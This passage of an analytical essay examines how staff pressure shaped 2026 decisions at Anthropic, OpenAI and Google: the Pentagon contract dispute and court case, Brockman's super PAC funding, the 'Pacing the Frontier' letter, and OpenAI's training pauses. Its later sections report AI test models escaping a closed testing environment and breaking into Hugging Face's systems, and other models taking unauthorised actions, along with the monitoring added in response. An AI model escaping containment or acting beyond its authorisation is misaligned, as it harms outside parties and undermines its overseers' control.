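Anthropic's lawsuit made private emails public, giving outsiders an unusual chance to apply the consistency test. In the emails, Amodei defended the same two limits for much the same reasons and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. He told employees in a February 27 memo that Anthropic had held its red lines "with integrity". The memo also called OpenAI's staff "gullible", and Amodei apologised for it after it leaked, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo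 calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. He softened his tone but still took the government to court.

Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. If so, the company was more flexible in private than Amodei suggested in his January essay, where he called for "bright red lines". Anthropic was also less firm about other commitments, since it revised its safety framework in the same month as the refusal.

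Anthropic's two limits have hardly been tested for whether they would survive a change of leadership, because Amodei still runs the company. Anthropic was still fighting the designation in October, which is some evidence of persistence. A harder test would come if a new chief executive could recover the Pentagon's business by dropping the limits.

### Where the court case stands

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. The California court blocked the government's actions on March 26, and on August 27 it ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the court found that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

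The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which heard the challenge under the other law, refused in April to suspend the designation. It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, and had hostile states in mind, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

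On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The designation under that law stands until the court acts.

### OpenAI signs and then changes its terms

While Anthropic faced Hegseth's deadline, Google and OpenAI employees circulated an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands on domestic mass surveillance and on killing without human oversight. More than 200 people had signed by February 27, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The count later passed 450, including almost 400 from Google, and about half of the signers gave their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI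 employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. By March 10 it was close to 900, according to Fortune (2026), and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put it at nearly 1,000.

More than 100 Google AI employees separately asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, for the same limits, according to The Decoder. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position, so at least one senior executive at Google seems to have wanted limits too. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

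OpenAI, which had publicly supported Anthropic's red lines, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed the same two red lines and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes". It barred OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not mention data the government buys, an issue Amodei had raised the day before.

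OpenAI's best defence was about enforcement. Anthropic had only written limits, and could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor stop a forbidden use. OpenAI would run its models in the cloud behind its own safety filters, with its own security-cleared staff involved. It argued that fully autonomous weapons would need models running on the weapons themselves, which the contract did not cover. So OpenAI forbade less than Anthropic had, but would be better able to detect and stop forbidden uses.

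On March 2 OpenAI published additional terms under which the Pentagon could not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying commercial data about them. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. OpenAI announced no change to the clause on weapons. According to SiliconANGLE, the two sides had reportedly not yet signed the revised agreement on March 3.

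Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the controversy.

The revision came three days after the original deal and answered a specific criticism, so it was very probably a concession. Employees were protesting and some customers were boycotting ChatGPT, and either group could have prompted it. The Pentagon had told OpenAI that it had no plans for mass domestic surveillance, so OpenAI's leaders could give the critics much of what they wanted on surveillance without putting the contract at risk, which Anthropic's leaders could not do.

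### Google's employees try again

In April 2026 news leaked that Google was about to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, a number that later rose to about 1,000, a quarter of the Maven total. Nolan reports that Google went ahead anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called the result "shameful".

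Google's terms appear to be the weakest of the three, although neither Google nor OpenAI has published a full contract.

| | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's terms before the dispute** | Forbidden if lethal | Mass surveillance forbidden | Almost none that Anthropic controls after delivery |
| **OpenAI's revised terms** | Forbidden where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Intentional domestic surveillance forbidden, including with purchased data | OpenAI runs its own filters |
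| **Google's terms** | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | Google must adjust its filters if the government asks |

Lawyers told Nolan that the phrase "should not be used for" places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. If Google's 2018 principles had still been in force, the protesting employees would have had a written promise to hold the company to. Instead, they were asking for a new restriction.

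The letter also came at a worse time. In 2018 Google could drop Maven and lose one contract. By 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had shown what could happen to a company that refused. Even managers who sympathised with the letter had a stronger reason to reject it than Greene and Pichai had in 2018.

The protesters also had less leverage. One former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers across the industry, and that companies now hoped AI might replace some engineers. She said Google had also learned from the earlier protest and had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. She is a critic who no longer works there, but an anonymous DeepMind researcher gave a similar account from inside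 the company, saying that many colleagues had not heard about the deal or the letter because Google had never clearly told staff about the negotiations.

Employees' loss of leverage and the harsher consequences of refusing both pushed Google in the same direction, so their effects are hard to separate. Google's size may also have mattered. The AI researchers who objected were a small part of a large company with other businesses, whereas a revolt of the same size at Anthropic or OpenAI would have threatened the main product. The DeepMind researcher hoped to use "the little leverage that exists" to get a commitment to more transparency.

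## OpenAI's distance from the super PAC its president funded

OpenAI's employees had more success in the spring of 2026 when they complained about political money. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had promised $50 million to a super PAC that campaigned against politicians who wanted to regulate AI. By mid-June, OpenAI had publicly distanced itself from the group, and Brockman had told staff that he had no plans to pay the second half. Most of the steps can be dated from federal filings, interviews and leaked Slack messages.

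### What Leading the Future campaigned for

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't donate to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in promised backing from Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and other technology investors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* that the group planned to oppose "policies that stifle innovation" and the politicians who supported them.

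The group says it supports federal rules, but in its first year it mostly fought state ones, including with a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override them. OpenAI had no apparent disagreement with that aim. Earlier in 2025, it had supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress. He had co-written the state's RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting requirements for the largest AI developers. The group spent about $8.2 million against him, while supporters of AI regulation spent more than $19 million for him, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026). Bores narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June. He later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according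 to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept.

The Brockmans each gave the main super PAC $12.5 million in 2025, together about a third of the $75.8 million it had raised by the end of June 2026. They gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. Sam Altman's largest political gift in 2025 was $7,000, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*.

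The couple's second $25 million was due in 2026. In February, Leading the Future told The New York Times that it expected the money in the first quarter, but it had not arrived by the end of the second, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

### Staff complaints and the May meeting

OpenAI staff were complaining about the donations by February. That month, Brockman told WIRED that the donations served OpenAI's mission, which made it harder to treat them as a private matter. Anthropic, meanwhile, announced $20 million for a super PAC formed to oppose those backed by OpenAI figures, according to Futurism. OpenAI researchers who disliked Brockman's politics could now see a rival employer funding the opposing side.

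In May, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. The agencies were working for Build American AI, a nonprofit that is affiliated with Leading the Future and doesn't have to disclose its donors.

At a tense meeting with OpenAI's global affairs team in May, employees pressed its head, Chris Lehane, to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC, one employee said in Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Employees also objected to some of OpenAI's own policy positions.

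Lehane was an awkward person to ask because he had advised on setting up the group, although he said he was no longer involved. In interviews that spring he said OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics". He also told WIRED that the company had explained to employees in internal posts that it did not directly fund any super PAC. The meeting suggests that those posts had not satisfied the employees.

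### From the June 1 post to Brockman's message

Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that chief strategy officer Jason Kwon previewed a public statement to employees on June 1. In the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. It described the Brockmans' involvement with Leading the Future as personal and said it neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations". It added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

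OpenAI and Brockman had already said much of this. A company spokesman told The New York Times in May that OpenAI and the super PAC were separate, and Brockman said on May 28 that the money came from him and his wife. The larger change was that OpenAI now set a standard for political groups, writing that they should be honest about whom they represent and avoid astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

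Some employees read that passage as a rebuke of Leading the Future, though OpenAI did not name the super PAC there. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, wrote that he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, was pleased that employees could now show the statement to congressional staff.

The post's timing makes it look like a concession. Employees asked for a specific clarification in May, and OpenAI published one by June 1. The company also gave up very little by publishing it, since nobody had to change their donations. The bargaining model would predict this, because it assumes staff have more influence over what the company says than over its policies.

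The argument continued on Slack for another ten days and included a warning that researchers might leave for Anthropic. The threat was believable for political as well as professional reasons. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, against Brockman's side. Anthropic's employees and executives also supported Bores's side.

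On June 11 Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction. He said he had been thinking about "how to turn the ship on it". He added that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

Brockman never announced the decision publicly. Outsiders learned of it on September 30, when The New York Times reported on the message. Semafor published Lovely's account of the Slack argument two days later. For more than three months, anyone judging OpenAI's politics by public information would have thought the second $25 million was merely late.

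### What OpenAI left out of the post

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, found that the June 1 post omitted Lehane's part in creating Leading the Future. It also reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had picked Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when asked.

Some of the people running the campaign also described OpenAI's role differently. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in a May 3 text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later how its leaders divided the work, he said "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt.

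Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to or been involved with Build American AI. It repeated that Lehane had been consulted when the super PAC was starting but had no current involvement.

Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. He also said that Leading the Future funded his group, Build American AI, so Brockman's money could have reached it without a direct donation. That would reconcile Leamer's first message with most of the denials, but not with his remark that the funders had a say. The group's donor list is private, so outsiders can't check.

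Days after OpenAI condemned astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X. One posed as an opponent of "doomers" and another as a doomer who posted violent imagery. After OpenAI tried to distance itself from the super PAC, the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role in creating it.

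Lovely, who is also a critic of OpenAI, argued in the newsletter Obsolete in September that the company's own employees were the main audience for these denials. According to Lovely, executives put layers between the company and the super PAC so that researchers, who are in short supply, would not feel responsible for the super PAC's conduct. People in Washington did not believe the denials. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist there, had told OpenAI employees that congressional offices routinely said "OpenAI wants" and then described what Leading the Future wanted.

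This argument fits Kwon's preview and Brockman's decision to tell only staff that he had stopped giving. But Jain wanted to use the post outside the company to correct the impression Kasten described. Lovely also made the argument before the public knew about the unpaid $25 million. If executives had wanted only to make staff feel better about the super PAC, Brockman could have relied on the post and kept paying.

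### OpenAI's move to a stricter Illinois bill

Employees were also unhappy that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded AI companies from liability for some catastrophes. These included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and at least $1 billion in property damage, according to PPC Land. Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, that also covered harm to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that SB 3444 was markedly weak and unlikely to pass.

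In the weeks after employees expressed their disappointment, OpenAI dropped its support for SB 3444 and endorsed a much stricter bill, SB 315. The legislature passed SB 315 in late May, before OpenAI's post about the super PAC, and it became law in July.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement that neither California nor New York has. Developers must also maintain an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, send monthly updates to the employees who use it, and give directors a quarterly summary. The signers of the 2024 letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" had asked companies to set up something similar voluntarily.

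Endorsing this bill had greater consequences for OpenAI's business than anything else the company did that spring, and staff can claim some of the credit. Employees told Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. A spokesperson responded that there was a lot of debate inside OpenAI, but that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drove its positions.

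Lehane gave a more strategic explanation in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. He said Congress was deadlocked and large Democratic states were going to regulate AI anyway, so OpenAI wanted those states to copy one another and together create a national standard, an approach he called "reverse federalism". He also thought that relatively strong safety rules could reduce public opposition to AI. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* likewise suggested in May that the company might have seen "which way the wind is blowing".

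Reverse federalism explains why OpenAI would back some Illinois law, and giving up SB 3444 was easy if the bill was going to fail. It explains OpenAI's acceptance of the audits less well. A company that wanted Illinois to match California and New York would have tried to remove them, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had expected OpenAI to try. Calvin had little reason to flatter the company, which had subpoenaed him the year before over his work on California's law, but he said its approach in Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset".

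Groups on Leading the Future's side of the industry were less comfortable with the audits than OpenAI was. On May 28 Build American AI supported the Illinois bill but warned that audits could become politicised or ineffective. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI therefore accepted an audit requirement that some of its president's political allies disliked, although Politico judged that the state laws OpenAI favoured were relatively weak.

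OpenAI still held the new position in September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do and promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acted. This is better evidence of a settled preference than the June post, but the employees who wanted regulation were still there and pressing for more of it. It is unknown whether OpenAI would hold the same position without them.

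### Employees fund a rival super PAC

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future, launched on June 18, a week after Brockman's message, according to Miller's *Guardrails Alliance Challenges Leading the Future in AI Regulation Politics* (2026). By mid-July, seven current OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who had worked on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000 of that. The researchers Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe also gave another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores. He said four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

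One person supplied about 93 percent of the money, so the total is a poor measure of how many employees shared his view. Donations to candidates are a better measure because federal law limits how much one person can give each candidate. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other congressional candidates, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, and that money must have come from a larger group. Even so, donors are the employees who care most about politics and can best afford to give.

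The employees gave Guardrails Alliance less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans had already given Leading the Future. Who the donors were mattered more than the amount, because a candidate accused of not understanding AI could point to support from people who built it. Sneha Revanur, Encode's president, also saw the donations as a sign that OpenAI's employees felt able to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

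Wolfe had welcomed the June 1 post but still gave money to the rival group. A statement of corporate neutrality was evidently not enough for him, perhaps because Leading the Future still had Brockman's first $25 million.

### Why Brockman stopped giving

Brockman may have had concerns of his own, including about the campaign against Bores. He said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. The first-quarter payment also had not arrived by the end of March, more than two months before the Slack argument. If he had already decided not to pay, he was conceding something he no longer wanted to do when he wrote to employees in June.

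The missed payment supports this explanation less than it first appears to, because staff were complaining by February. Brockman could have been hesitating because of the complaints, waiting for a better moment, or delaying for purely financial reasons. No public record shows him telling Leading the Future before June that he had changed his mind.

Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, emphasised the public backlash against AI and data centres, which had made association with the group politically harmful. More than 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party's leaders to refuse the group's money, but they wrote their letter in September, too late to have influenced a decision Brockman announced to staff in June. If he had been mainly worried about public opinion, he would also have had good reason to say publicly that he had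 stopped giving, but he kept quiet.

Brockman's message is the best evidence that staff mattered. He wrote it after employees had argued for ten days, and he described the super PAC as a distraction for "people here". Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company, although it had an obvious interest in saying so. Most likely, Brockman already had doubts about how the super PAC was spending his money, and employees led him to act on them. The documents don't show whether he would have resumed payments if staff had stopped objecting.

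The decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would sacrifice for safety. It saved Brockman $25 million. He gave up some influence over elections and perhaps some goodwill among the other donors, but OpenAI had more to lose from resignations. Curi reported that competition for the most sought-after AI researchers had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Keeping even one such researcher could be worth more to the company than the unpaid $25 million.

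The dispute did not visibly weaken Brockman either. By August he was becoming more involved at every level of the company and building a new leadership team, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

Leading the Future managed without the money, as Andreessen Horowitz had supplied $50 million and the network still had $34 million in late October. The group had softened some of its positions after OpenAI changed its own, and had even endorsed the RAISE Act while opposing the man who co-wrote it. OpenAI still shared one of the group's aims. In late September it was among the backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new organisation that planned to work with local politicians to prevent bans on building data centres.

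## The July 2026 staff letter on pacing AI, and OpenAI's pauses

Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter to the US government published on July 28, 2026. Several of the company's senior executives signed it too. The letter asked nothing of OpenAI, whereas in the argument over Brockman's donations less than two months earlier, employees had wanted something from their own leaders. Over the next few months, OpenAI twice paused parts of its training and held back a new model. The letter may have contributed to those decisions, but the dates and OpenAI's stated reasons suggest that the main cause was incidents in which its own models did things nobody had authorised.

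### What the letter asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. It warned that nobody could predict how much this would speed up progress, and that there was a real risk AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Society might therefore need "the option to buy time", but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together did not exist. The letter asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

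The signatories did not ask any company to slow down, either immediately or after a model reached some level of danger. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories also did not ask the companies to start building the tools themselves, though John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the companies to do so.

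Because the request was so narrow, people who disagreed about a great deal could sign it. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed but opposed any stop. Dean Ball, who had joined the company that month, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to plan for it.

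In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz praised the letter's wording and thought it was ambiguous on purpose. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, criticized the phrase "address emerging risks". He complained that it would make the public think of test models breaking into other companies, while the signatories could privately mean machines that replace humanity.

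The letter is therefore good evidence that many employees wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, but it provides little evidence of how many wanted OpenAI to slow down that summer.

### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Its website later showed 1,171, and the total had passed 1,300 by September, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day had 330 signatories from OpenAI. By that evening there were 350, according to a tally by Andrew Trask that Mowshowitz quotes.

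| | Share who signed | Signatories, July 28 | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| **OpenAI** | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The 3.3 percent of OpenAI employees who signed the letter can't be compared directly with the 97 percent who demanded Altman's return in 2023. The company was more than 13 times as large by 2026, and many of the new employees presumably had nothing to do with training models. Also, unlike in 2023, nobody's shares depended on the letter.

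The signatories' seniority was more unusual than their number. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann signed. OpenAI's signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist; Mark Chen, the chief research officer; and Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta's chief scientist also signed. Press accounts of the prominent signatories mention neither Altman nor Hassabis.

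Pachocki and Chen help run the research that the letter proposed to pace. If they wanted OpenAI to train its models more slowly, they could have told Altman without a petition. Executives and cautious employees at OpenAI agreed here, at least that the world needed a way to slow AI development.

Signing also carried little risk for employees, because the chief scientist signed the same letter. About three quarters of the first 1,134 signatories gave their names, whereas all four current OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024 withheld theirs. Because the risk was low, the named signatures are weaker evidence of strong feeling than they would have been two years earlier.

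Several people who left OpenAI in 2024 signed the letter alongside current staff, including Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, and Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Ilya Sutskever as a signatory. An industry-wide letter lets people who have left a company resume arguing with it from a competitor, whereas Hirschman expected them to stop arguing once they left.

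### The companies' replies and Altman's change of position

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic noted that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed, and linked the request to its June research on AI that improves itself. OpenAI's statement was vaguer and did not mention its employees. It said that "at some point in the future" AI might speed up AI development so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to help build the tools for that in work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to CNN's report, republished by ABC7 as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

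On the day the letter appeared, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for what the models could do. He wanted to do this in a way nobody could mistake for regulatory capture or collusion among the leading companies, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese news site Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技, 2026). The worry about collusion was justified. In September, Altman's support for Amodei's call for the industry to slow down helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

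This was a reversal for Altman, who had avoided signing earlier calls for a slowdown and had objected that one in 2023 lacked important technical detail about where a pause was needed. The new letter also had hardly any technical detail, but it didn't ask for a pause.

The day after the letter appeared, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His account makes it hard to treat OpenAI's endorsement as a concession to staff pressure. He may have exaggerated the company's part, since he had a reason to associate himself with a popular letter that his chief scientist had signed. Even so, some of the executives who might have resisted the letter evidently wanted it.

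OpenAI gave up very little by endorsing the letter, because it called on somebody else to act. Fudenberg and Koh's model shows that an AI company that cared only about profit could have endorsed it too.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had a more immediate reason to want agreed rules. In the two months before the letter, the Trump administration had restricted frontier models while publishing few criteria for doing so. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer limited versions first. A company in that position might prefer known international rules, even ones that could slow it down, to decisions it could not predict.

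### Where the letter came from

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The letter appeared a week later, so the break-in may have prompted it. Nolan thought the incident had spread alarm inside the companies. Viemccoy wrote that "recent events" had shown the need to put more resources into alignment.

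The signatories, however, wrote about AI systems that design their successors. They did not mention the break-in at Hugging Face, which had little to do with that concern. Anthropic had made the same argument seven weeks earlier. *When AI Builds Itself*, published on June 4, made it the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way of pausing, according to Axios. Anthropic had also argued, in almost the same words as the letter, that the world lacked the tools to pace AI's acceleration deliberately. Its employees then supplied 533 of the letter's first 1,134 signatures, or 47 percent.

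A week would also have been a short time to settle a text, consult OpenAI about it and collect more than a thousand signatures at competing companies. The organisers probably started before the break-in became public, though no drafting history has come out. Most likely, the idea came largely from Anthropic and the incident made more people at OpenAI willing to sign.

The break-in seems to have affected Altman, among others. He described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". If it changed his mind, OpenAI adopted its new position on pacing because he was persuaded, not as a concession to staff.

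### The August pause

OpenAI began restricting its research before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have caused those early measures. After the break-in, OpenAI shut down the more capable of the two models, which was an internal prototype, and limited researchers' access to it. It also stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work in which they could run code or reach the internet, and then reviewed those projects one by one. Altman had also said publicly, before the letter, that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

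On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. The company also slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

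OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts estimated that investigating the break-in used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That is a small sum for a company that hoped to sell shares at a valuation above $1 trillion. The lost research time probably mattered more, since rivals could keep training while OpenAI's engineers rebuilt its systems.

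OpenAI also began requiring automated checks on every reinforcement learning run and evaluation in which its stronger models used tools, and this requirement continued after the pause. It estimated that the checks used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work they monitored.

The figure is similar to the 20 percent that OpenAI promised the Superalignment team in 2023, but it is a share of only the computing power used by the monitored work. If that work used 30 percent of the company's computing power, monitoring it would take another 6 percent. More importantly, managers in 2023 could refuse the safety team's requests and give the computing power to someone else. Under the 2026 rules, a researcher who wants to train a strong model with tools must have the monitoring, so skimping on it would delay the research that managers care about most.

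In September Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training partly in response to the employees' letter. The letter may well have made a pause easier to defend inside OpenAI, whose leaders knew that hundreds of their researchers were worried. But the signatories had not asked for a pause, and the main reasons OpenAI gave were the break-in and Astra's test results, along with rapid progress in its research.

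The comparison with Anthropic also counts against the staff explanation. Anthropic's employees had signed the letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, yet OpenAI paused first. On August 14 Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September Anthropic had also taken steps to pause while it investigated unauthorised actions by its own models. Both companies paused to deal with what their own models had done, although a comparison of only two companies can't settle much.

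Government pressure may explain why OpenAI publicised the pause so thoroughly. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, and the Senate later investigated the break-in. OpenAI could reasonably hope that visible restraint would make Congress less severe. This explains less well why the company restricted its research as soon as it connected its models to the break-in.

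The slowdown of Astra is better evidence of a settled preference, because OpenAI had adopted the relevant rule in April 2025, long before the letter or the incident. Its leaders accepted that "cannot rule out" was enough, though they could have rejected the finding or insisted on stronger proof that the model was dangerous. Altman wrote on X that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety.

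OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI described the new version as an extension of the old one. A company that wanted to escape its own rules might say the same, so it matters a lot whether the new text still requires safeguards during development.

### A larger training run ten days later

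OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28, ten days after announcing the pause. It told reporters this on September 8, at a briefing about a mathematical breakthrough. By then it had also released Astra, about a month after saying it would slow the model down.

The August measures delayed OpenAI's work by weeks, but the new run shows that they did not make the company give up a larger model. Neither staff nor lawmakers are known to have asked for the run. Competition explains it well enough, and OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares.

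A company that paused only until its safeguards were ready should resume once they were, so resuming doesn't prove that the pause was for show. But the August statement set no measurable standard for resuming, so outsiders couldn't judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or run out of patience. It is also unclear whether this was the large run the company had put on hold.

The day after that briefing, Lehane repeated the commitment to pacing in a post written for lawmakers. He wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and that it wanted shared standards for when everyone should do so. He also said that, because of the recent jump in capabilities, OpenAI now supported some bills it had not endorsed before. The company's lobbying was therefore consistent with what Altman had said on the podcast in July.

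### The promise to let evaluators in

On September 12, Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees. He was following Anthropic, which had just made the same pledge in Amodei's essay on pacing. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), outside experts responded within a week with a letter, backed by Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for working inside the two companies.

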